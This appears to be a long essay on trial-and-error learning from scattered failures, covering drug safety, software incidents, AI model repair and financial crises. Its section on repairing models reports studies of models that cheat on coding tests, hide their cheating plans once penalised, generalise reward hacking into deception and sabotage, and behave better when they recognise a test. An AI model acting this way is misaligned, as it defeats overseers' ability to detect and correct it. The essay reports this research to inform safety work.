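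In November 2004 Graham told a Senate committee that Vioxx might have caused as many as 55,000 premature deaths. He compared this to two to four jumbo jets crashing every week for five years, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *FDA's Drug Safety System Fails to Protect Public*. Merck's chief executive replied at the same hearing that nobody could estimate the number from the available data, as Pink Sheet's *Merck, FDA Dispute Safety Reviewer's Estimate Of Vioxx-Related Events* reports. Even if Graham's figure is several times too high, the comparison is apt because investigators would have responded to the first crash within hours.

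*Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest estimate, 1.3 million extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events worldwide. It comes from multiplying APPROVe's 16 extra events per 1,000 patients by 80 million users. The estimate is probably much too high, because the patients in APPROVe took the drug for up to three years, while many ordinary users took it for a few weeks.

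### Looking for the heart attacks in health records

Patadia and colleagues checked retrospectively when each kind of data could have revealed the problem. For VigiBase they used a relative of the PRR that pulls ratios based on few reports towards 1, so that one or two chance reports do not raise an alarm. The heart attack signal crossed the usual threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, after Merck had withdrawn the drug. Many more reports then arrived, and by 2008 the statistic was about 24 times the threshold. Of the 2,422 heart attacks in the database, 93% had happened before the withdrawal. Doctors, patients and perhaps lawyers reported them after learning from the news what to suspect.

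The study may understate how much evidence of harm the reports contained. Patadia and colleagues list search terms for acute and silent heart attacks, but not the database's plainer term, "myocardial infarction", under which doctors could have filed many cases. The FDA was also already reviewing notifications of possible heart problems with Vioxx in February 2001, according to *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance*. Still, the signal the study found came after Vioxx was withdrawn, too late to serve as a warning.

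A randomised trial can reveal a common harm that no doctor suspects. If 4,000 people took the invented arthritis drug for a year and 4,000 took a placebo, about 80 would have heart attacks on the drug and 40 on the placebo. Chance would produce such a large gap less than once in 1,000 trials. But the same trial would probably miss the liver failure, which affects one user in 10,000. There would be a 67% chance that nobody in the trial had it:

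0.9999^4000 ≈ 0.67

Linked health records allow a similar comparison among far more people. Hospitals record heart attacks and pharmacies record prescriptions whether or not anyone connects the two. Using European databases that covered about 30 million people, Patadia and colleagues found that a signal appeared in the third quarter of 2000, four years before one appeared in VigiBase. Patients taking Vioxx had heart attacks at 4.5 times the rate of non-users. This figure is almost certainly inflated, because the method did not correct for other differences between the two groups, and the ratio later settled around 2.

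Moslemzadeh and colleagues tried two methods on patient records kept by British doctors. They compared people currently taking Vioxx with similar people who had stopped, and found a clear excess of heart attacks, strokes and heart failure after three years of sales. They also compared the three months before each patient's event with earlier periods for the same patient, which gave a signal after two years. The second result is less convincing than it looks, because Vioxx was new and its use was growing, so patients were more likely to be taking it in any later period, whether or not it harmed their hearts.

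Both teams also knew which drug and which illness to examine. A system that checks 1,000 drugs against 100 illnesses makes 100,000 comparisons. If one in 40 raises a false alarm, investigators have to separate 2,500 false alarms from any real danger. Health records would probably have strengthened the case against Vioxx by 2001 or 2002, when VIGOR had already given people a reason to look. Whether the records alone would have revealed the danger is much less certain.

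The FDA began building such a system, called Sentinel, in 2008. By 2016 it covered data on 178 million health plan members, according to Patadia and colleagues. Its analysts can therefore check a suspicion without waiting for thousands of doctors to share it.

### How long correction takes

*Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers drugs that companies or regulators removed from sale between 1953 and 2013. In 71% of cases, the best evidence of harm was individual case reports. Voluntary reports can therefore reveal harms, but a list of withdrawn drugs cannot include those whose dangers nobody noticed. The share of withdrawals that relied on case reports has also fallen, from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008.

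The median delay between the first report of a reaction and the first withdrawal was six years, or three for drugs launched after 1960. Reactions were reported sooner in newer drugs, but faster reports did not lead to faster withdrawals. Regulators also failed to learn from one another, or at least to agree, since 39% of the products were withdrawn in only one country.

Most corrections are milder than a withdrawal. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) describes a study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues of 222 drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 32% had a new safety problem serious enough for official action. There were 61 prominent "boxed" warnings, 59 safety announcements and three withdrawals. These results show that testing before approval misses a great deal and that regulators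 go on learning afterwards, though the study could count only the problems that somebody found.

### Making the first errors small

Clinical trials are a form of trial and error, but researchers limit the size of any error before they start. In Phase I, they look for basic toxicity, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. They then test safety and benefit in patients, usually hundreds in Phase II and thousands in Phase III. They can stop at any stage.

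Suppose that a drug would kill one person in 20. A trial with 50 volunteers has about a 92% chance of at least one death:

1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92

If a drug kills 5% of the people who take it, a trial of 50 people would probably kill two or three of them. That is terrible, but if a million people bought the drug, 50,000 would die. Researchers can reduce the harm further by spacing out the first doses. In London in 2006, six healthy men received an experimental antibody called TGN1412 within a couple of hours of each other. All six became critically ill, but they survived. European regulators afterwards advised researchers to give a risky new drug to one volunteer first and wait before treating the next.

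Small, short trials can miss rare and slow harms. Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. Such a trial has about a 90% chance of missing a reaction that affects one person in 10,000, which would harm about 100 of a million later users. When drugs are approved on less evidence, more of their harms are discovered after they go on sale. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* finds that of 52 cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on limited evidence, 36 later needed a safety action, half of them within about two years. Early approval may still be justified, since people with advanced cancer may reasonably accept more risk for an earlier chance of treatment.

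OpenAI's iterative deployment follows a similar design, which can limit ordinary errors such as bad tax advice but works less well when one user can harm many other people. A toxic drug in a trial harms only the volunteers who take it, but a single tester who got useful help with a biological weapon could endanger people who had never used the model.

### Approval regulation for frontier AI

In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus suggested to Congress that AI needed something like the FDA. Carpenter and Ezell examine what that would involve. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must test a product before taking the next step, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow that step. The regulator's power to refuse improves the tests, because the company has to run them the way the regulator wants. The company also wants permission for its next product,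 which gives it a reason to behave well even when its own caution fades, as seems to have happened among the 146 drug companies.

This works for drugs partly because a drug's molecule stays the same, whereas a developer can retrain an AI model, and a customer can adjust it further or connect it to new tools. If a regulator approves a model in March and a software firm modifies it in April, someone has to decide whether it is still the approved product. Such changes also make reports harder to analyze. Analysts can calculate a drug's PRR only if they know which reports concern that drug, and a complaint about one version of a model may not apply to another.

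Regulators also know roughly what to look for in a drug. Doctors have studied liver damage for decades and can estimate how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Carpenter and Ezell think that nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability of many harms from advanced AI, and that there are some harms nobody has thought of. Unlike a drug, a model may also deceive its testers.

For AI, an approval decision at the point of sale may also come too late, because someone could steal an unreleased model, whereas a failed drug usually sits harmlessly on a shelf. Carpenter and Ezell consider requiring approval before a large training run instead. Such runs use so much computing power that data centre owners could detect many of them, and supervision would be easier if only a few companies carried them out. Cheaper training methods or developers in other countries would weaken that control.

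Thierer and other opponents of licensing would rely on lawsuits and self-regulation. Carpenter and Ezell answer that medicine has both alongside approval. A stronger objection, in Wildavsky's spirit, is that delay also causes scattered harms. Someone who dies because a good drug arrived two years late looks like any other patient who died of the disease, so the public blames regulators much more for approving a drug like thalidomide than for delaying a good one. An AI regulator would face the same lopsided pressure. It might also fail to get follow-up studies finished. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

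Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approving frontier AI may not exist yet, but could develop. Drug regulation took most of a century to reach its present form, and countries learned from one another as it grew. In *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Carpenter (2024) adds that governments may find AI rules easier to reverse than rules in other fields, so they could try parts of the system without committing to all of it. But he and Ezell concede that gradual learning is a poor plan if the worst harm could come early and be irreversible.

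By their analysis, approval looks most promising for AI products with one fixed purpose and a measurable result. A tool for detecting sepsis is a good candidate because a hospital can count the cases the tool missed. A general-purpose model that people use for contracts, homework and medical questions is a much worse candidate.

### AI harms that people would and would not report

A few reports can be enough to reveal a type of AI error if the harm is as distinctive as the birth defects caused by thalidomide. Lawyers had misquoted real cases for centuries but hardly ever cited cases that did not exist, so a judge who found several invented cases in one brief soon had a good idea of the cause. An AI agent's deletion of a company's database is also easy to notice and trace, because the result is startling and the agent's activity log usually shows what it did.

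Other AI errors would only make familiar problems more common. People already miss deadlines, write insecure software and turn down good job applicants. If a chatbot makes them do so slightly more often, each case will have an ordinary explanation, as each Vioxx heart attack did. If 2% of taxpayers normally miss a deadline, but 2.2% of the ten million who rely on an AI adviser do, the adviser has caused 20,000 missed deadlines. Ten out of every eleven users who missed one would have missed it anyway. Nobody could tell which cases the adviser caused, so collecting more complaints would not help much.

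A randomised comparison with about 80,000 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is far beyond most university studies but easy for a company with millions of users. AI companies already show different versions of a product to random groups to see which one people prefer. Merck discovered the danger of Vioxx in trials that it ran for commercial reasons, and an AI company could find harms in its own commercial tests if it counted the right outcome. With so many users, it could also finish the comparison before the model was replaced, whereas the British records needed at least two years of Vioxx sales.

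Counts of AI incidents need the same caution as the later Vioxx reports. Complaints about chatbots and vulnerable users may jump after a widely publicised death only because families have started to suspect the chatbot. To find out whether the harm itself had become more common, researchers would need to compare users with similar non-users, using outcomes recorded mostly by hospitals, schools and tax offices. An AI company can see that someone asked about a tax deadline, but it would need the tax office's records to find out whether the form arrived on time.

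## Do fixes for small failures prevent large ones? The record of software

Software engineers can often find the cause of a failure more easily than drug regulators can. A doctor cannot repeat a patient's heart attack to see whether Vioxx caused it, but a programmer can run a faulty program again with the same input and watch it fail. Partly for this reason, computer security has become one of the best examples of learning from small failures scattered among millions of users, though the record is worse for software failures unrelated to hacking.

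### From the Morris worm to bug bounties

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copied itself across the early internet. It reached perhaps 6,000 machines, about a tenth of those connected, and made many of them too slow to use. A friend of Morris's posted anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but few people saw them in time because many administrators had disconnected their machines to protect them. Within weeks the US Defense Department's research agency set up a response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, now called the CERT Coordination Center, so that anyone who found a flaw would know whom to tell.

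In the 1990s, software companies ignored many reports of security flaws, and some threatened the researchers who sent them. Some researchers retaliated by publishing every detail, which forced the companies to act but also helped attackers. The usual compromise today is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the company privately and publishes after a deadline. CERT adopted a 45-day deadline in 2000.

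Security products also used different names for the same flaw, so it was hard to tell whether two reports described one problem or two. In 1999 MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, started Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each flaw its own number. It began with 321 entries and by 2024 was growing by about 40,000 a year. Companies began to pay for reports of flaws. Netscape offered the first well-known "bug bounty" for faults in its web browser in 1995. Bounties give people a reason to look for flaws that have not hurt anyone yet.

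One flaw that Morris used shows why this system works so well. A program called fingerd, which told people who was logged in to a computer, set aside 512 bytes of memory for each request but never checked the request's length. The worm sent 536 bytes. The extra bytes overwrote the address of the computer's next instruction, so the computer ran the worm's code instead. Anyone with the same kind of machine could reproduce the fault by sending the same 536 bytes. The cause was a single careless line, and adding a length check worked on every copy of the program.

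But thousands of other programs also failed to check lengths. The Code Red worm of 2001 and the Slammer worm of 2003 exploited the same kind of mistake, long after programmers had fixed fingerd. Fixing one flaw prevents large attacks through that flaw, but whether it makes software safer overall depends on how many similar flaws remain and how fast programmers add new ones.

Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter tried to measure this in *Milk or Wine* (2006), using 7.5 years of reports of flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers take security unusually seriously. The original code got safer, with people reporting fewer and fewer flaws in it. But people took at least 2.6 years to find half of the original flaws reported during the study. Google has had faster results by targeting a whole type of mistake. It started writing new Android code in programming languages that prevent most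 memory errors, and the share of Android's security flaws caused by such errors fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024.

### How slowly people install patches

A patch protects only the people who install it. In March 2017 Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows that the US National Security Agency had discovered and kept secret for its own use. Two months later the WannaCry worm used the flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England. Every victim running a supported version of Windows could have installed the patch beforehand.

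Verizon's 2024 *Data Breach Investigations Report* looked at flaws that attackers were known to be using, which organisations have most reason to fix. Organisations took about 55 days to patch half of them, and about 8% remained open after a year. Some of this delay is reasonable, since a patch can break other software and a hospital cannot restart its systems whenever it likes. But the delay means that people often remain exposed to a flaw after others have learned from it.

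The catalogues and deadlines also cover mainly security flaws. An accounting error, for example, gets no catalogue number, and nobody outside the company offers a reward for finding it. For such failures, software teams are supposed to hold a postmortem, a review of what went wrong and why. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues note that organisations rarely do this consistently, even though software failures are estimated to cost trillions of dollars a year.

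### Therac-25

The Therac-25, made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer with radiation. Only eleven were in use, so AECL should have found it easy to compare reports from different hospitals. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, some of them fatal.

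The first known victim, a woman in Georgia, sued AECL in November 1985, but there is no evidence that the company told the engineers who dealt with later accidents. By then a patient in Hamilton, Ontario, had also received an overdose. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault there, so they guessed that a small switch had failed, modified the machines and announced that they were now at least 100,000 times safer. That December a woman in Yakima, Washington, developed red stripes on her hip after treatment on a modified Therac-25. AECL told the hospital that the machine could not have caused them and that there had apparently been no similar cases. Leveson and Turner write that nobody acknowledged that the machines in Georgia and Yakima had malfunctioned until people understood the later accidents.

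Two accidents at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, finally exposed the fault. Two patients received fatal overdoses three weeks apart, with the same operator running the machine, according to Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015). Both times the screen showed only "Malfunction 54". The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce the message at will. She had selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed to electrons. If she finished the correction within about eight seconds, the machine fired the powerful beam meant for X-rays without the metal parts that normally weaken and spread it. AECL's engineers could not reproduce this either until Hager told them to type faster.

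The same flaw had already caused harmless trouble in AECL's older Therac-20, which had separate electrical safeguards that cut the power. At the University of Chicago, fuses blew whenever a new class of students began practising on a Therac-20 and entered settings in unusual ways. The blown fuses were precursors of the deaths in Texas, but because the safeguards prevented harm, they seemed a minor maintenance problem, and nobody investigated them until after the deaths.

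As a first fix, AECL told hospitals to remove the key that operators used for corrections and tape over its contacts. It later repaired the software. But in January 1987 another patient in Yakima received a fatal overdose because of a different bug, a counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass and made the program skip a safety check. AECL agreed only after this accident to add hardware that would stop the beam whatever the software did.

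A medical physicist's account, *Therac-25 Accidents* (2024), also blames the obscure error message and the machine's failure to shut itself down permanently when something was clearly wrong. Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that no authority ever officially investigated the accidents, so much remains unknown. The main lesson has not lasted especially well. Thirty years later, Leveson found in *The Therac-25* that engineers still often replaced hardware safeguards with software because they believed that software doesn't fail.

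### Horizon

The British Post Office had many more cases than AECL and took much longer to connect them. From 1999 it installed Horizon, an accounting system now run by Fujitsu, in its branches. Many branches were run by self-employed sub-postmasters, and if Horizon showed more money than a branch had in its till, the Post Office expected the sub-postmaster to pay the difference. It prosecuted about 700 sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015, mostly for theft or false accounting. Some went to prison, and many more lost their savings.

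A software error that makes money seem to disappear looks just like theft, much as a heart attack caused by Vioxx looked like any other heart attack. Helpline staff often told sub-postmasters that nobody else was having trouble. The sub-postmasters also had little chance of proving a fault in court, because English judges presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and Fujitsu held the evidence.

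Fujitsu could see every case of an error, across all branches, but only when somebody looked. In 2015 someone at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash. The screen froze, so they kept pressing Enter, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, which made the branch appear £24,000 short. Once Fujitsu knew what to look for, it searched its records and found 112 similar events at 88 branches over five years. A typical affected branch would have seen the error only once.

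Journalists and victims connected the cases, while the Post Office spent twenty years treating reports of a fault as evidence against the people who made them. *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009, and others recognised their own experience. Alan Bates, who had lost his branch in 2003, brought victims together in a campaign group. In the end, 555 claimants sued the Post Office and obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls in branch accounts.

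In both cases, the organisation that could have compared the reports had a strong reason to believe its product was sound. AECL's engineers could not make the machine fail, so the company was not hiding a bug it understood. But it treated this failure to reproduce a fault as evidence that there was none. An AI company can easily make the same mistake, because its models may give a different answer when asked again.

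Leveson and Turner add that the Therac-25 was unusual in involving coding errors. Most computer-related accidents come instead from requirements that left something out, so the program does what its designers asked for and still causes harm. Programmers cannot find such a fault by checking the code against the specification, because the specification itself is wrong.

### CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Windows. About 8.5 million of them crashed, according to Microsoft. Hospitals postponed operations, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many crashed machines could not stay on long enough to receive the correction. Staff had to delete the bad file from each of these by hand.

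In its own analysis, published that August, CrowdStrike traced the crash to a mismatch between two parts of the program. One expected 21 pieces of information, and the other supplied only 20. The company had introduced the mismatch months earlier, but the first updates of that type told the program to ignore the 21st piece. The July update told the program to check it, and the program tried to read memory that it was not supposed to touch. The earlier updates had caused no crashes for customers to report, so even a perfect system for collecting small failures would have collected none from them.

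This was a common-cause failure, which is hard to predict from everyday faults, even when there are many of them. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each have their own computer system, and each system fails on one day in 1,000. On an average day one hospital is down, and its patients can go to another. Now suppose all 1,000 share one system that fails just as often. The average number of failures is the same, but all the hospitals go down together about once every three years, and patients have no other hospital to go to. Someone who counted failures for a year would probably find none and conclude that the shared system was safer.

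CrowdStrike did have more general warnings. In April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee sent out an update that mistook a vital part of Windows for a virus, and computers around the world kept restarting. Studying McAfee's mistake would not have revealed CrowdStrike's mismatch, but it could have taught any company not to send an update to every customer at once. CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main program in stages, but until the outage it exempted the small, frequent updates that helped it respond quickly to new attacks. Small failures are therefore better at revealing weak procedures than at revealing the particular fault that will cause the next disaster.

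### PHP2Shell

PHP is a free programming language that about 70% of websites use. In 2024 the security firm Quarkslab audited its source code for two months, concentrating on the most critical parts because money was short, according to the PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025). While PHP's developers were fixing a problem the audit had found, one of them noticed another in how PHP handles memory. Someone suggested that an attacker might be able to use it, but nobody could see how.

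The developers tried to fix it, but Constantin (2026) explains in *A structural failure* that they disliked every repair they considered. One would have stopped older programs from working, another would have made it easier to crash websites, and a third would have forced changes to thousands of add-ons written by other people. The small team made decisions by consensus and had more obvious problems to deal with, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language, later called the delay "a structural failure".

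*PHP2Shell* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that in early August 2026 a security firm called Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to develop an attack that could seize control of computers through PHP. Calif reported two flaws on 11 August. OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Trail of Bits found the same two in their own audits, according to *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026). The developers had given one of the two flaws a low priority in 2024, which was reasonable because nobody knew how to exploit it. That judgement no longer held once AI made it much easier to look for a way.

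The developers then spent about ten weeks on a repair that changed around 200 files, while large web hosts prepared to install it before the details became public. The flaws stayed secret until the final days. On 20 October their catalogue numbers appeared on forums, and Calif accidentally published a video of its attack working. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) adds that another security firm confirmed the flaws before the agreed time. The PHP Foundation released the patches on 21 October, a day early.

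Attackers moved quickly. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon had recorded an attempt to use the flaws four days before the patches. It also describes operators spending the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP at all. The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it and millions by the next day. Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that one security startup built a working attack in less than a day.

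Compare that with Verizon's figure of 55 days to patch half of the most urgent flaws. If organisations patched at a steady rate, the share protected after one day would be about 1%:

1 − 0.5^(1/55) ≈ 0.013

Yet the expected wave of break-ins did not come, at least at first. By 26 October attackers had sent more than 50,000 malicious requests to one research group's decoy servers and sensors, and another researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoys he had deliberately made easy to attack. But SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported no sign of mass exploitation. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, credits the early patches at big hosts and the luck that the flaws were hard to exploit reliably.

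On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had faced an emergency or overreacted. Both could be partly true. Taking hundreds of government and company websites offline was expensive, and nobody knows how many attacks it prevented. The danger also remains. Greig cites an estimate by Cisco's security researchers that about half of the vulnerable systems may never be patched, partly because PHP's developers no longer update the old versions that many websites use.

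PHP2Shell is still moderately good news for trial-and-error learning, because defenders found the flaws, told one another and repaired the most important systems before attackers did much damage. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to help defenders as earlier automatic bug-finding tools did. But AI also makes this method harder to apply, because maintainers now have to deal with many more flaws, including old ones they had safely ignored, and users have less time to install each repair. The foundation has changed its procedures so that a serious flaw with a disputed fix reaches its leaders sooner, but it cannot make the owner of a forgotten website install the repair.

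### Repairing a model is different from repairing code

All of these repairs depended on someone reproducing the fault, finding its cause and changing the code, and each of these steps is harder with an AI model.

Models often give different answers to the same question because companies deliberately add some randomness, but answers can vary even without it. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked a model the same question 1,000 times with the randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. The server had grouped requests differently depending on how busy it was, which slightly changed the order of the arithmetic. When they made the arithmetic independent of the grouping, all 1,000 answers were identical. Engineers can therefore make a model's failures reproducible if they have the exact model, the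 full conversation and enough control over the computers, but a user who complains about a wrong answer usually has none of these.

Rare faults are also expensive to test for. If a model makes a certain mistake once in 1,000 attempts, engineers need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it:

1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 0.95

After retraining the model, they need another 3,000 attempts without a mistake to be reasonably sure that the error rate has fallen at all, whereas Hager could reproduce his machine's error once he learned how fast to type.

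Finding the cause is harder still. Researchers can sometimes identify numerical settings in a model that seem to hold a particular fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. But Peter Hase and colleagues showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that where a fact seems to be stored is a poor guide to where to edit the model to change it, and that editing a different place can work just as well.

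Researchers have had more success with one fault. *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Jan Betley and colleagues, reported that GPT-4o, after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, also gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming. Researchers at OpenAI reproduced the effect and found a pattern of internal activity, associated with villainous characters, that largely controlled it. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour restored the model. This is about as close as anyone has come to ordinary debugging, but the researchers already knew the cause of the fault because they had introduced it themselves.

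Retraining can also remove the visible signs of a fault without fixing the fault itself. Researchers at OpenAI, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), studied a model that cheated on programming tasks, for example by making tests pass without solving the problem. In its reasoning, the model often wrote down its plan to cheat, so they trained it with a penalty for writing such plans. The model continued to cheat but stopped writing down its plans, which had been the best evidence of the problem.

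*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, describes a similar result. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also became willing to deceive people and sabotage work. The researchers then gave it ordinary safety training on chatbot-style conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. An engineer who tested the repair only in conversations would have declared it a success, much as AECL did after changing the switch in Hamilton.

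But Anthropic's researchers also found repairs that worked better. More varied safety training helped, and so did preventing the cheating. Oddly, telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting stopped it from generalising to worse behaviour. This suggests that a company that understands why a fault arose has a good chance of repairing it, much better than if it only trains against the examples that people happened to report.

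Repairs are also hard to confirm when a model can recognise a test. Bronson Schoen and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as deliberately underperforming or hiding relevant information. Their *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognised more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this recognition itself made it behave better. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in ordinary use, and they could not say exactly how much.

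In most of these experiments, researchers had created or encouraged the fault, so the results show how retraining can go wrong, not how often it does. Retraining works for many everyday faults. For example, models invent fewer court cases than they used to, and nobody had to find the settings responsible. The evidence is most worrying for deception, because a model that has learned to hide a fault can produce the same test results as one that no longer has it.

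AI companies have one great advantage over PHP's developers. Most people use the leading models on the companies' own servers, so a company can replace a faulty model for everyone in an afternoon, without waiting for millions of people to install an update. A bad repair can reach everyone just as quickly, as CrowdStrike's did. Companies can reduce this risk by giving the new model to a small group first. If that group gives it a million tasks a day and it fails badly on one in 100,000, there will be about ten serious failures a day, probably affecting ten different people. The company could learn from these failures before releasing the model to everyone else, but only if it could recognise all ten as the same problem.

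## Do survived shocks make the next one worse? The record of financial crises

A repaired computer program usually stays repaired until somebody changes it, but people in financial markets change their behavior in response to repairs. If a new rule makes lending safer, banks may lend more, and if a rescue calms a market, investors may borrow more. Some financial shocks have led to repairs that lasted for decades, while others did so little lasting damage that people became more confident in a system that was still fragile.

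### Three shocks that led to repairs

In October 1907 two speculators tried and failed to corner the shares of a copper company, and depositors rushed to withdraw their money from banks connected with them. The New York Clearing House, an association of banks that settled payments and helped its members in a crisis, lent to those banks and stopped the runs. But the panic spread to trust companies, which competed with banks for deposits and mostly did not belong to the Clearing House. Trust companies kept about 5% of their deposits in cash, compared with 25% at national banks. *The Panic of 1907*, by Moen and Tallman, describes how the Clearing House refused to help Knickerbocker Trust, which closed the next day. US industrial output fell by 17% in 1908.

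In 1913 Congress created a central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), which could lend to banks in a panic. Humpage (2023), in *On the Origins of the Federal Reserve System and Its Structure*, calls the severity of the 1907 panic the proximate factor in the Fed's creation. In January 1906 the banker Jacob Schiff had predicted a terrible panic unless the currency system changed, but Congress acted only after the panic came, and took six years. The reform also left some institutions unprotected. In 2008 the worst runs again began outside the protected group, this time at investment banks without direct access to the Fed.

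On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, fell by 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Many investors were using "portfolio insurance", a strategy of selling automatically as prices fell. Each round of selling lowered prices and set off another, as Bernhardt and Eckblad explain in *Stock Market Crash of 1987*. The exchanges had no power to stop trading. Traders also had to pay for options and futures two days before they received the money from selling shares. Regulators later aligned the payment timetables, and exchanges introduced circuit breakers, which halt all trading after a large fall. The current US thresholds are 7%, 13% and 20%. Falls of 7% halted trading on four days in March 2020.

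Circuit breakers for the whole market did not help on 6 May 2010, when the Dow fell more than 600 points in about five minutes and quickly rebounded, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Approves Rules Related to ‘Flash Crash’* (2012). Many individual shares had fallen much further. Exchanges first tried pausing trade in any share that moved too sharply. In 2013 they began a pilot of a better method, which blocks trades outside a band around the recent price. It became clear on the turbulent morning of 24 August 2015 that under this method shares could reopen at inaccurate prices and then stop trading again, so the exchanges changed how shares reopen. The SEC, which regulates US securities markets, made the price bands permanent in its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019). SEC economists found some evidence that the bands had reduced extreme, short-lived price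 swings, although the result depended on the method of analysis.

Few examples of trial-and-error learning are better than this one. But the exchanges had a precise record of every trade, and the rule cost them so little that they approved the final version unanimously. A limit on borrowing is much harder to keep because it reduces profits in every good year.

### The rescue of Long-Term Capital Management

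Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for wealthy people and institutions. It mostly bet that gaps between the prices of related assets would narrow. The gaps were small, so it borrowed heavily to make the bets worthwhile, and it earned about 40% a year in 1995 and 1996. By the end of August 1998, it held more than $25 of assets for every dollar of capital it had started the year with. At that ratio, a 4% fall in the value of the assets wipes out the capital.

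Russia devalued its currency on 17 August and suspended payments on some of its debt. Frightened investors sold risky assets around the world, so the gaps widened in many markets at once. LTCM lost $1.8 billion that month. The Fed feared that if the fund defaulted, its lenders would all sell the same assets and damage markets that were already fragile. On 23 September, at a meeting hosted by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 14 firms agreed to put in about $3.6 billion, none of it public money, in exchange for 90% of the fund.

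The President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the Treasury, the Fed, the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), diagnosed the problem well in *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999). It found that lenders had known too little about the fund's other debts, and that risk models based on calm years had not accounted for the chance that many markets would fall together. LTCM's level of borrowing was not unusual. The five largest investment banks had an average of $27 of assets for each dollar of capital. The group recommended more disclosure and better risk management but held back from stronger measures. It warned that "even painful lessons recede from memory with time" and noted that lenders had already begun to relax the stricter terms they had imposed after the crisis.

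LTCM had also signed derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Their face value was more than $1 trillion. Far less money than that was at risk, but nobody outside LTCM could see its total position because it had negotiated many of the contracts privately. Brooksley Born, who chaired the CFTC, had proposed in 1998 that her agency supervise private derivatives. Other regulators and the industry objected that the business would move abroad, according to American Banker's *Regulators Would Leave OTC Derivatives Alone*.

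A week after the rescue, the chairmen of two congressional committees asked the President's Working Group on Financial Markets to study these contracts. Richard Lugar, one of the chairmen, told a U.S. Senate hearing in 2000 that the request had followed LTCM's near collapse, but that they had also been concerned that the CFTC might regulate derivatives on its own. The group replied in *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), after Born had left. It unanimously recommended that Congress exclude most financial derivatives between sophisticated parties from the law that the CFTC enforced. Congress broadly did so in 2000, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000* explains.

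The regulators reasonably argued that doubt about whether courts will enforce a contract can itself cause a panic, and that clear rules would make it easier to set up clearing houses, which protect traders when one of them defaults. But Congress did not require traders to use clearing houses until 2010.

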